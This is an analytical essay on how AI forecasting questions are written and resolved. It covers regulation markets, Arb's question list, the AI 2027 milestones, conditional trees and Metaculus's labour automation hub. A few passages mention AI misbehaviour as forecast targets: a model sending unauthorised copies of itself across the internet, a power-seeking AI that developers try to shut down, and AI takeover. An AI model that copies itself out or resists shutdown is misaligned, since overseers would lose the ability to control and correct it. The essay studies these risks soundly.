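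The order meets most of the conditions, since it came from the federal government in 2026, concerned AI companies and singled out models by their capabilities. But companies can decline, so the order imposes no new requirement on them and shouldn't count under this wording. Forecasters seem to have read it that way. Metaculus listed a "watered down" order among the factors that lowered the forecast, and the question was still open nearly eight weeks after the signing.

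The question would almost certainly have resolved yes if the order had required cooperation instead of requesting it. A question about whether the president would set up a safety review for advanced models would also have resolved yes. A forecaster could therefore have lost points despite correctly predicting what Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the first federal review system for such models and an important shift in policy.

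Another difficulty is that outsiders can't check whether companies participating in the framework take on duties that are binding in practice. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and was still withholding it in early November. It is also unclear whether the request to OpenAI to stagger a release was binding in practice, since a company may find it hard to refuse the government even though a request is neither a law nor an executive order.

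By early December Congress had passed none of the major bills on advanced AI. The Manifold trader also cited the GUARD Act, which had cleared a Senate committee and would require chatbots to make safety disclosures and check users' ages. Even if it became law, it would probably fail the fourth condition, because it covers only one type of product. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that appeared in the same week as the order. It would count only if the president signed it by December 31 and the final text still contained a requirement based on capability.

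Legislators can amend a bill, rename it or fold it into a larger one, so a question tied to a bill's title can resolve No even when the bill's contents become law. The contest question avoids this by describing the contents, but someone must then read the final text, possibly hundreds of pages, and decide whether a clause is a "requirement".

Readers noticed how much depends on such definitions. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked what "AI created" meant in the contest's question about a hit song, because their estimate ranged from 5% to 80% depending on the definition. Another regretted that Metaculus had annulled a 2025 question about an AI placing a Starbucks order. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, complained in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that prediction markets and Metaculus ask too few questions and trip people up with resolution criteria. For the June order, though,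 the strict criteria were useful because they kept a voluntary arrangement from counting as a safety requirement.

### Comparing the forecast with betting markets

Polymarket ran a real-money market on whether the US would enact an AI safety bill before 2027. The rules, copied in full on ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027*, require a signed bill that bans creating or releasing certain systems, limits training, limits use, or mandates human oversight.

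| Date in 2026 | Platform | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---:|
| January | Manifold | Law or order | 37% |
| May 9 | Manifold | Law or order | 26% |
| May 11 | Polymarket | Law only | 30% |
| June 3 | Polymarket | Law only | 9% |
| June 26 | AI Digest | Law or order | 16% |
| July 26 | Metaculus | Law or order | 21% |

The two prices recorded closest together, on May 9 and May 11, were four points apart. Manifold's market resolves to whatever Metaculus decides, so it is a bet on the contest question, though its price can differ from the Metaculus crowd's forecast. The Polymarket figure comes from Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027*, which recorded no trades in the previous 24 hours and only about $1,900 available to trade against, so a single modest bet could have moved the price a long way.

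It looks wrong for "law only" to be more likely than "law or order", but the two questions count different laws:

| Possible event | Metaculus | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary order of June 2026 | No | No |
| An executive order that makes safety tests mandatory for the most capable models | Yes | No |
| A law that only makes such tests mandatory | Yes | Probably no |
| A law that bars chatbots from certain uses with children | No | Probably yes |

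A trader could therefore accept both prices by expecting Congress to act on chatbots before it acts on advanced models, so the small gap in May is weak evidence that the two groups agreed. By June 3, the day after the order, Polymarket's price had dropped to 9%. The order couldn't count under Polymarket's rules, but traders may have concluded that it made Congress less likely to act.

The passing of time also explains part of the decline. If a law or order is equally likely on any day of the year and the chance at the start of January is 37%, the chance for the rest of the year falls to 26% by May 9 and 18% by July 26, even with no news. The actual forecasts were 26% and 21%. The close match is partly luck, since only a handful of traders set Manifold's January price and the market moved up and down in between. Still, a falling forecast on a question with a deadline doesn't show that people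 have learned something.

### Older questions about regulation

Forecasts on other questions about US AI regulation vary widely. In October 2025, 162 people on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that the US would pass a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026, while 114 people gave a 25% chance of a federal law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks before January 20, 2029. The second forecast had been 35% in August and did not rise by the end of that month, which was the subject of Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025).

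At the same time, 65 people gave a 72% chance that new US law would regulate powerful open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, more tightly than closed-source AI before 2028. Such a law wouldn't have to mandate safety checks, so the forecasts don't necessarily contradict each other. But it's hard to see why a crowd that thought safety checks unlikely by 2029 would be so confident about stricter rules for open-source models a year earlier.

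In autumn 2025, 105 forecasters, including bots, gave a 15% chance that the US would have passed a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2026, on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models* (2025). In June 2026, 59 people gave an 85% chance on the version with a 2030 deadline. The longer deadline can make a large difference because a modest law passed at any point in four sessions of Congress would be enough.

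Metaculus has also asked about European law. *Metaculus launches Future of AI series based on research* mentions that the series covers the EU AI Act.

The record of resolved questions is too thin to show whether the crowd is good at forecasting regulation. *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (will_aldred, 2024), which covered the period before 2025, drew 48 forecasters. Their final forecast was 1%, and the question resolved as no. That gives a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001, but the question stayed open until December 31, when anyone could see that no restriction was coming. A fair test would use early forecasts on dozens of questions, including enough that resolved as yes to distinguish skill from always predicting that no new law will pass.

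## How do research groups' lists and scenarios become forecasting questions?

Open Philanthropy also commissioned a list of AI forecasting questions from Arb Research, a small research consultancy, because it wanted better models of how AI would progress. Gavin Leech, Nuño Sempere, David Mathers and Misha Yagudin wrote hundreds of questions, and Sempere (2023) published the list in *AI safety forecasting questions* on December 6, 2023.

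The subjects range from chip factories to military AI. Each question has one to three stars for importance. Arb also labelled most of the three-star questions with one or more suggested uses.

| Suggested use | Example from the list |
|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | How much computation will the largest training run have used by 2030? |
| Longer research project | What fraction of labour will AI automate between 2023 and 2035? |
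| Rough estimate | How many working graphics chips are there worldwide? |
| Data gathering | By what year will AI be the main designer behind at least 15% of new US patents? |
| Possibly unresolvable | How likely is the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's computation to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet? |

The grades aren't entirely consistent. The question about graphics chips got three stars, although a note beside it calls its relevance "not that high" and recommends it as a warm-up. Arb also called the line between tournament questions and unresolvable ones "fairly arbitrary".

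Arb also recommended that Open Philanthropy ask the questions on Manifold this time if it could use only one platform, partly because everyone would learn from trying it. Arb thought the Forecasting AI Progress tournament had seen "bounded success" and that Manifold might run a similar one better. Manifold is also less strict about how questions are worded, so it could take more of the list. The tournament's accuracy record supports Arb's view of the tournament, but Arb was proposing an experiment and had no results showing that Manifold was better.

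Eight weeks later, some of the questions appeared on Metaculus anyway. The series, *Future of AI* (2024), opened on January 31, 2024, and had 20 questions by mid-2026. Will Aldred, Metaculus's research analyst for AI, adapted part of Arb's list. Metaculus also included some of its existing questions because they matched items on the list, so fewer than 20 of the questions were new.

### What changed on the way to Metaculus

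Arb asked how many winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, would have spent at least a year trying AI safety research by 2025, 2030 and 2040. Metaculus asks only whether any will have done so before 2026, 2030 and 2036, in *Will a Fields medalist have spent at least a year trying AI safety research*. This is easier to resolve, because an administrator needs to find only one example, but a yes won't show whether one medallist or ten have done so. The 2026 part resolved as no. In June 2026, 24 forecasters put the chance at 21% for 2030 and about 50% for 2036.

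Metaculus kept another question closer to the original. Arb asked whether at least one leading lab would have no internal safety team by 2026, and by several later dates. "By" could mean on each date or at any time before it. On Metaculus, the 2026 part resolved as yes, but 41 forecasters gave a 28% chance for 2030 and 20% for 2036. Those forecasts make sense only under the first reading, because under the second, the yes for 2026 would have settled the later parts too.

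The answer also depends on how "leading lab" is defined. Arb counted any lab that, within the past two years, had done a training run at least a hundredth the size of the largest ever at the time. After Grok 4, a lab would need only about 5×10²⁴ FLOP to qualify, less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Under this definition, one small company without a safety team could determine how the question resolves.

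Arb's treaty question differs more from its Metaculus counterpart. Arb asked whether the US and China would sign a treaty "designed to stop a dangerous AI arms race". Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed* defines the treaty by its contents rather than its purpose. An administrator can check the contents by reading the text, whereas governments often disagree about why they signed something. A treaty unrelated to an arms race, such as one on sharing safety tests, would also count if it involved monitoring AI development.

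Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) differs from this by only a few words, but it requires more, because a US president can sign a treaty that the Senate never approves, and the country would then not be a party to it. Around the start of 2025, 19 people gave a 35% chance that both countries would sign before 2030 and 71% before 2040. On the "party to" version, the forecasts were 19% and 40% after the part covering 2025 had resolved. Doubts about the Senate could explain the lower forecasts, but with crowds this small, so could a few forecasters with different views.

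Arb set aside some questions, including how much more a year's work by a top 1% safety researcher reduces the risk of an AI takeover than a year's work by an average one. The answer could affect whom a funder hires or supports. But nobody can observe the same future with and without one researcher, so Arb described the question as a poor fit for a tournament and suggested a few rough estimates instead.

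### When nobody can look up the answer

The same difficulty affects many of the questions that people care about most. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives several reasons, starting with vague terms. Yagudin knew of at least five ways to define human-level AI. Even the price of computing power is hard to determine. In Sempere's example, a company raises $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and pays them the same $1 billion for chips and data centres, so it's unclear what the computing power cost.

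Even a well-defined question can have a timing problem, because prizes are paid after the outcome. If AI permanently takes power from humanity, no one will award the prizes. Very good outcomes also distort the incentives. If AI makes everyone immensely rich, a $1,000 prize for predicting it is worth little, so a forecaster who wants money has reason to overstate the probability of futures where $1,000 still matters.

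A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a crowd gives a 40% chance to a major AI-caused blackout, and a government responds by fixing the power grid. No blackout happens, so the crowd gets a Brier score of 0.16, while someone who ignored the danger and said 5% gets a nearly perfect 0.0025. A question writer could instead ask for the chance of a blackout if the government does nothing, but nobody can resolve that question once the government acts.

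Sempere also thought that AI forecasting had too little connection to decisions. One of the first questions in the AI Progress tournament was about the share of US economic output that software and information services would contribute in late 2030. The answer might help someone understand AI, but it's hard to see which grant or policy would depend on it. Arb's list includes templates meant to be more useful for decisions, which a funder could fill in. One is whether a chosen judge would, in hindsight, consider a particular safety research agenda to have been worth a $10 million investment in 2023.

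Someone has to decide how such a question resolves, and many on the list name a "resolution council", a group that would use its own judgement when no official source can settle the question. Arb's definition of automation shows why a council might be needed. It measures how many fewer hours people would need to work in a later year to produce everything they produced in 2023, or close substitutes. Arb guessed that, by this standard, about 95% of the secretarial work of 1960 has been automated. No statistics office publishes such a figure, so a council might have to do a small research project to find it.

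A council of experts could also resolve questions about neglected benchmarks such as QuALITY by estimating what current models would score. For some events that are hard to verify, such as an AI persuading someone to commit a crime, Arb suggested that a question could resolve to the council's probability that the event had happened, although Metaculus's yes/no format doesn't allow a question to resolve to, say, 70%.

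The drawback is that forecasters have to predict the council's opinion as well as the event. For a question about 2050, they would be predicting the opinions of people nobody has chosen yet. Metaculus's question about "Buck's informed prediction" resolved as ambiguous even though forecasters knew who the judge was. Metaculus still relies on its administrators to resolve questions, which favours questions that an outside source can settle and leaves out some that Arb considered most important.

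### From a published scenario to milestones

Other series start from an outside partner's research or writing. Metaculus lists ten questions in a robotics series with Epoch AI and seven in a series with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, based on his newsletter, *Understanding AI*.

The 16 questions in the AI 2027 series cover a whole scenario, also called AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027. This leads to very rapid progress and an arms race between the US and China, and machines take over most cognitive work by 2027 or 2028. ChristianWilliams (2025) announced the series in *Forecast AI 2027* on June 12, 2025, thanked the scenario's team for its input and invited readers to suggest more questions.

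Alexander and Lifland already had connections with Metaculus, and Dean is probably the romeodean who wrote the GAIA question. The questions are more likely to match what the authors meant because the authors helped with them. A partner's involvement could also influence which questions Metaculus asks.

To test the scenario, question writers have to break it into milestones. The series uses milestones about what AI can do, how the race between countries develops, and how far governments step in. Each milestone needs its own resolution criteria. For instance, "AI agents begin to automate AI research" could mean that a company announces it, that a survey of researchers confirms it, or that AI completes some share of the work. On a loose reading, it had happened by 2026, when AI was already speeding up coding at Anthropic.

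AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) uses a stricter milestone, the "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do the work of a leading AI company's best programmers much faster and more cheaply. The paper forecasts when the leading company will develop one internally, so outsiders might not find out until later. All of its forecasts gave a substantial chance that this would happen by the end of 2027. In May 2025, Lifland revised the model after feedback, which moved the expected dates somewhat later.

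The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the speed the scenario predicted. If that pace continued, an event it placed at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, would instead happen after 37 to 47 months, between spring 2028 and early 2029.

The wider Metaculus crowd expects slower progress than the scenario describes, but treats something like its timing as a real possibility. In the second half of 2026, about 1,800 forecasters gave a median date of September 2027 for "weakly general" AI, which has to meet an easier standard than general AI. The middle half of their forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For general AI, the crowd's median was November 2030, with about a 25% chance of arrival before the end of March 2028.

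The crowd also expected a longer gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* was 32.3 months, from 332 forecasters, while the comparable period in AI 2027 takes up only part of a year. The two sets of dates aren't fully comparable, because AI 2027's forecasts assume no pandemic or war, no deliberate slowdown and no serious supply problems, while the crowd has to allow for all of these. Some of the crowd's later dates may therefore reflect the chance of such disruptions rather than doubts about the technology.

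Splitting a scenario into questions also makes it easy to overestimate how likely the whole scenario is. If it has 16 independent milestones, each with a 70% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. Real milestones aren't independent, since an AI breakthrough would make several more likely at once, so the true figure would be higher. It still can't exceed the chance of the least likely milestone. Separate questions also lose the order of events. AI 2027 claims that automated research *causes* the rapid progress, and yes answers to separate questions about the two wouldn't show that.

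### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions in a different way. Instead of starting with a list or a story, it asked people what they would need to see to change their minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe the study, which Open Philanthropy funded. It ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and worked in four steps:

1. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability for the "ultimate question", whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.
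2. Each person named events that would substantially change that probability and that had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases only if an earlier event in the tree had happened.
3. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with resolution criteria.
4. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about the ultimate question if it happened and if it didn't.

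The answers give each question a value of information, which measures how much a person should expect the answer to change their beliefs. In an invented example that uses the squared change, someone thinks a disaster has a 10% chance and a certain warning event has a 20% chance. They would raise their estimate of the disaster to 26% if the event happened and lower it to 6% if it didn't. These beliefs are consistent, because 0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% = 10%.

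If the event happens, the estimate changes by 0.16, and if it doesn't, by 0.04. The expected squared change is 0.2 × 0.16² + 0.8 × 0.04² = 0.0064. A question that revealed whether the disaster would happen would score the maximum, 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The question about the warning event therefore scores about 7% of the maximum.

A more dramatic event can be worth less. Suppose an event would raise the estimate from 10% to 90% but has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The expected squared change in the estimate is about 0.00064, a tenth of the value for the milder event. The answer will almost certainly be no, which would barely change this person's estimate.

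McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. The table shows the five highest-scoring questions from each group, with scores given as an average percentage of the maximum value.

| Subject of the question | Where it came from | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---:|
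| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems strip many people of basic rights or access | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Success of "superalignment" research | Platforms | 0.28% |
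| A long-running bet on the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Brain emulation | Platforms | 0.23% |
| Machines match human intelligence | Platforms | 0.14% |
| Restrictions on computing power | Platforms | 0.13% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was 11, but the difference was not statistically significant.

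The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms. People often answer a popular question because they care about its subject, and nobody chose the ten popular questions for how informative they are about extinction. The ratings also come from only eight people, most of them sceptical that AI would cause extinction, who made some of their judgements very quickly. The result is good evidence that popularity is a poor way to find informative questions about this risk, but much weaker evidence about how useful the platforms' questions are for other purposes.

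The questions from the interviews were also more often about concrete harms from AI (20%, compared with 7% on the platforms) and alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend (20%, compared with 12%). They were less often about faster AI progress (36%, compared with 48%).

### Putting the trees on Metaculus

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened on August 12, the day the institute released its study. The series consists of the ultimate question, four of the most informative indicators and four "conditional pairs". In each pair, forecasters enter one probability of the ultimate outcome if the indicator event happens and another if it doesn't. Once it is known whether the event happened, only the forecast for that case can be scored.

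A conditional pair shows what people would believe after an event, not what the event would cause. Aldred raised this distinction in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had first stripped many people of basic rights or access. Aldred pointed out that such an event could be evidence of a dangerous world and could also make extinction less likely by frightening governments into acting.

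The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each part of the tree, and that these experts might not have expected this type of warning to prompt much response. In another of its studies, with many of the same participants, people worried about AI said that warnings involving many deaths or great damage would lower their estimate of the final risk. The type of warning can therefore affect whether people raise or lower their estimates, or the answers from so few experts may have been unrepresentative.

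The ultimate question also has the incentive problem that Sempere described. Anyone who correctly predicts that fewer than 5,000 people will survive is unlikely to be alive to collect points, so a forecaster who cares only about their score should enter the lowest probability allowed, whatever they believe. The indicators that resolve by 2030 are more useful for scoring. As these indicators resolve, the institute proposes to check whether forecasters change their beliefs as much as they said they would. If they don't, the values in the table will show only how much forecasters expected to change their beliefs.

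The method's other weakness is the work it takes. Producing 75 questions took more than 20 interviews, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two per interview in future or using language models for some of the work. Language models can now do much of the writing. The system in Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues' *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) turned 2,500 starting points into 1,499 finished questions and could also resolve them. Questions that people write carefully can also be flawed. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* reports that Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems.

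Bosse and colleagues wanted many difficult questions for testing AI forecasters, but a question can be difficult and clearly worded and still have an answer that changes nobody's mind. Finding the informative questions would still require asking people what they would believe if the answer were yes and what they would believe if it were no.

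## What do foundations and policy clients commission, and what do they get?

Metaculus sells organisations forecasts and the tools for making them. It offers partners a private copy of the platform for their own staff, workshops with experts, and the services of its Pro Forecasters. A sponsor can also pay for a public tournament.

Clients get different things from Metaculus. In September 2025, Metaculus published an eight-page outlook that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Pro Forecasters. It contained predictions about the budgets of two US research agencies and the reasoning behind them. The investment firm Bridgewater wanted job candidates, so it ran a contest with Metaculus from January 12 to March 13, 2026, with $30,000 in prizes and a chance of a job or internship for the most accurate forecasters. Some of the questions were related to AI, such as whether AI companies would lay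 off at least 200 people by mid-March.

### The Labor Automation Forecasting Hub

Metaculus launched a much larger project on April 20, 2026, with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation. Renaissance raises money from wealthy donors for funds that each pursue one idea for several years. The Schultz foundation also supports research on how well employers invest in their workers. In *AI, Jobs, and What Comes Next with Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy*, Garg, Renaissance's president, told Sarlin and Kornell that the debate about AI and jobs kept shifting with each new remark from a chief executive or report from an economist, and that he wanted people with good forecasting records to reason about it systematically.

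The hub is a public web page that displays forecasts from a tournament. *Labor Automation Tournament* (christian, 2026) announced the tournament on April 7, when it had 93 questions. Each year counts as a separate question, so employment of software developers in 2027, 2030 and 2035 counts as three. The questions cover 15 occupations, total employment, wages, working hours, college degrees, new graduates' job prospects and the share of national income that goes to workers. Most cover only 2030 and 2035.

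The answers to the occupation questions will come from a yearly survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's main source of employment data. The bureau advises caution in using this survey to measure trends, partly because it sometimes redefines occupations. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* accounts for redefinitions by converting any later figures back to the 2025 definitions.

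The forecasters include members of the public and five paid Pros, who needed at least 75 scored questions to qualify. Outside specialists also contribute, and 33 people from universities, foundations, think tanks and government bodies advised on the project. Metaculus thanks these advisers by name but notes that they don't necessarily agree with the forecasts.

The $35,000 in prizes has three parts:

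- $5,000 goes to the eight best commenters, judged on the quality of their reasoning, for comments posted before September 2026.
- $10,000 rewards accuracy on questions that close by the end of 2030. Metaculus will pay it in 2031.
- $20,000 rewards accuracy on the longer-term questions. Metaculus will pay it in 2036.

Most of the money for accuracy will therefore not be paid for a decade. At 4% interest, $20,000 paid in ten years is worth about $13,500 today, and the winners have to share it.

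### How the forecasts changed after the launch

At the launch, the crowd expected 1.9% fewer US jobs in 2030 than in 2025, and 3.4% fewer in 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2025) had projected 3.1% growth from 2024 to 2034. Metaculus headlined its announcement with this contrast, and its chief executive, Deger Turan, presented it to a policy audience on the *Scaling Laws* podcast, recorded three days after the launch (Frazier and Turan, 2026).

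Several of the launch figures soon changed a great deal. All the figures in this table are medians for 2035, or averages of medians:

| Forecast for 2035 | Launch, April 20 | June 5 | December 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total employment, compared with 2025 | −3.4% | −2.0% | −2.2% |
| Employment in the three occupations with the worst forecasts | −17.2% | −8.3% | −9.6% |
| Employment in the three occupations with the best forecasts | +4.6% | +8.7% | +6.9% |
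| Unemployment among new graduates | 12% | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| Community college and trade school awards | +26% | +6.0% | +9.6% |
| Average working week, in hours | 34 | 35.5 | 36.5 |

The June figures come from a statistics page, Metaculus (2026), and the December figures from a later version of it. Metaculus's launch announcement called the two groups of occupations the "most AI-exposed" and "least AI-exposed". But Metaculus picks the groups by taking the occupations with the highest and lowest forecasts for 2035. The "most AI-exposed" group will therefore always have the largest forecast losses, so the contrast between the groups can't confirm that exposure to AI causes job losses.

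The members of each group can also change. At the launch, registered nurses, restaurant servers and schoolteachers had the highest job-growth forecasts. By December, engineers and physicians had replaced servers and schoolteachers in the top three, while nurses remained with a forecast of 11.8% more jobs. The median for restaurant servers fell from +8.2% in June to −1.8% in December. Software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives for services were at the bottom in both April and December.

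These swings matter to anyone using the hub to plan. Kornell told an audience of educators about the forecast of a 26% increase in awards from community colleges and trade schools. A college that took this as a reason to expand would have seen the forecast fall to 6% within seven weeks. In December, the middle half of the forecast ran from −5% to +34%, which still included the original figure, but the median alone didn't show how uncertain the forecast was.

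Some of the movement probably has little to do with news about AI. The tournament was only weeks old at the launch, and the Community Prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts. For total employment, the platform's formula gave just over half the weight to the latest seven of 37 forecasts in June and the latest ten of 61 in December. A few newcomers with different views can move the median even if nobody else changes their mind.

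### How much of the decline is due to AI?

None of the main questions mentions AI as a cause. Metaculus attributes most of the expected decline to AI partly because it treats official projections, which show employment growing, as a baseline with little or no AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, raised expected growth slightly, to 3.5% between 2025 and 2035. That would add 5.9 million jobs to the 170.3 million of 2025, while a 2.2% fall would remove about 3.8 million.

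However, the official projection already includes some effects of AI. The bureau expects AI to create jobs in electricity generation and data centres, and to contribute to the loss of 752,100 office and administrative jobs. It is generally conservative in adjusting for new technology, for example by waiting for convincing evidence of a lasting change. It advises readers to pay more attention to the direction and relative size of its projected changes than to the exact numbers.

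Metaculus has a better test, which is to ask the same crowd about a world where AI progress stalls. Metaculus (2026) gives these medians for December 5:

| Condition | Employment in 2035 compared with 2025 | Forecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI benchmark scores stagnate | +0.7% | 48 |
| The economy keeps growing | −1.2% | 41 |
| No condition | −2.2% | 61 |

The crowd expects employment growth to be about 2.9 percentage points higher if AI stalls than it does otherwise. Its overall forecast is 5.7 points below the bureau's, so continued AI progress explains only about half of the gap.

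Existing AI could account for some of the remaining gap. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be in* lists as one reason that a system as good as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, could become cheap enough to run for hours, even if the best models stopped improving. It also lists demographic change, low immigration and a possible crash in technology shares. A crash is more likely if AI disappoints investors, so the stalled-AI forecast may include job losses unrelated to automation. Different people also answered the two questions, and the two forecasts differed by only 1.9 points in June. Metaculus has promised a comparison that probably uses only its Pro Forecasters, which would remove the difference in crowds.

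The condition that the economy keeps growing has a smaller effect. It raises the forecast by one point, so fear of a recession explains only a small part of the decline.

Economists expect less disruption, at least up to 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, covered academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The institute reports that economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI can run businesses as well as a competent chief executive. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, but the share of people in the labour force to fall only slightly, about as much as an ageing population would cause on its own. The Metaculus crowd's median forecast for 2030 is not very different, a 0.9% fall in employment. The crowd's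 large disagreement with official figures is about the five years after 2030.

### What forecasters add to exposure ratings

Researchers have rated occupations by how much their tasks overlap with what AI does well. A job can rate highly and still survive, so these ratings aren't predictions. Schoolteachers have high ratings, but Metaculus forecasters expect only 3.3% fewer of them by 2035. According to Metaculus, forecasters think parents and schools will want people in classrooms. Warehouse workers have low ratings because their work is physical, yet forecasters expect robots to take over more of it by 2035, and the median forecast for labourers and movers is −6.5%.

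The Pro Forecasters disagree about how quickly jobs will disappear. One pointed out that the number of photo processing workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had made their work nearly obsolete. Another, Ľuboš Saloky, expected about 11% fewer jobs overall by 2035. On Metaculus' *Software Developers* page, Nathan Metzger calls programming the first job "on the chopping block", while Adonis da Silva thinks AI could become superb at programming within two years without eliminating the job.

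Forecasters also expect the number of developers to fall by 10.4% and their wages to rise by 9.7%, which Frazier and Turan discuss as a "wage paradox". One possible explanation is that companies stop hiring juniors, which would be consistent with the hub's gloomy forecasts for new graduates. Suppose a firm pays five developers $80,000, $90,000, $100,000, $120,000 and $150,000, so the median is $100,000. If the two lowest-paid jobs disappear, the median rises to $120,000, although nobody has had a raise. A higher median wage therefore isn't necessarily good news for workers.

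### What the spread and the number of forecasters show

The median forecast is a 2.2% fall in total employment, but the spread is wide. The middle half of the forecast runs from −11.3% to +4.5%, so the crowd considers the bureau's 3.5% growth plausible. The crowd also gives a 25% chance to a fall of more than 11.3%, or over 19 million jobs. A government planning unemployment insurance should probably care more about that possibility than about the median.

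A wide spread can occur because each forecaster is unsure or because confident forecasters disagree. To distinguish the two, the statistics page gives the earth mover's distance. If a forecaster's probability curve were a heap of earth, this would be the average distance the earth had to move to form the crowd's curve. For total employment in 2035, the typical distance is 11% of the question's range, or about 6.6 percentage points. The site's median is 5.5% of the range, half as much, so forecasters disagree unusually strongly on this question. For software developers in 2035, the distance is 12.1%.

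The questions attract a respectable number of forecasters by the site's standards. In December, each had between 25 forecasters (on the finances of poorer families in 2030) and 63 (on graduates working in jobs that don't need a degree). Metaculus gives the site's median as 27 and calls questions with 60 or more forecasters "well-populated". Four of the 93 questions reached that level. The *Animal Futures tournament update* (2026) counted between 48 and 71 forecasters on the original questions of another Metaculus tournament, and between 8 and 17 in one on global health.

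Prieto detected no gain in accuracy beyond about 25 forecasters, so the hub's crowds are probably large enough to keep one person's odd opinion from mattering much. But 60 people who read the same news can share the same mistake. The five Pros may also make up a fifth of the smallest crowds, so the public and professional forecasts aren't independent checks on each other.

Neither the spread of forecasts nor the number of forecasters shows whether the crowd is right. Metaculus acknowledges that these questions cover a longer period than most on its site, and the good record it cites comes mainly from shorter-term questions. The 2027 questions will be an easy first test, because the crowd's median forecast is no change in total employment.

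### Economists who would prefer a market

The sharpest criticism of the incentives appeared in a newsletter connected with *Justified Posteriors*, Benzell and Fradkin's podcast on the economics of AI. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* argues that few people have enough reason to do detailed work on which jobs will disappear and when. In a footnote, it dismisses Metaculus's contests on the subject because they have few participants and small rewards.

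A Metaculus employee replied below the essay that the tournament did have financial incentives, listing the $35,000 in prizes, the paid Pros and the outside specialists. The reply doesn't address the complaint that the rewards are small. The $30,000 for accuracy comes to about $320 per question, spread over all the winners. Another reader called the prize pool tiny and pointed to a single video game match with $1 million in bets on Polymarket. That comparison exaggerates the difference, since the money traders bet mostly passes from losers to winners and isn't a reward for accuracy.

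The essay proposes that AI companies, other technology firms and donors pay traders to take part in markets on employment and wages in each occupation. Once a market was busy, it might continue without the subsidy. Unlike survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters, traders would risk their own money. But traders whose money is tied up for years would need to earn at least as much as a safe investment would pay, which the essay acknowledges is a weakness. It therefore suggests markets that run for one, two and five years, while the hub's forecasts extend nine years ahead. According to the essay, nobody knows how much subsidy would be enough.

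The hub's own backers sympathize with this idea. In Work Shift, two authors from the Schultz foundation and an investor called the hub a "forecasting pilot" and argued for private investment in a prediction market for jobs. They suggested that large employers could pay for it in return for early access to the forecasts. That arrangement would delay the information for workers and colleges.

### Threshold 2030 and AI Pathways

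Metaculus had worked with economists before, at the Threshold 2030 conference in Boston on October 30 and 31, 2024. It hosted the event with the research group Convergence Analysis, using money from the Future of Life Institute. The *Conference Report* lists participants from organizations including Google, OpenAI, the United Nations, MIT and the OECD. The 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters considered how the economy would change under three scenarios of how capable AI might be by 2030. They produced 80 pages of analysis and more than 100 pages of raw writing and results.

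On the hub's main questions, two people can forecast the same fall in employment for opposite reasons, one expecting modest AI that companies adopt quickly and the other expecting powerful AI that regulators hold back. Giving everyone the same scenarios makes them assume the same AI, so any difference between their forecasts must come from their views on the economy. The drawback, as with conditional pairs, is that most of these forecasts can never be scored.

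Two projects share the name AI Pathways. One was the 2025 tournament on the Foresight Institute's two scenarios. The other was a series of workshops that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held on the risks and regulation of AI.

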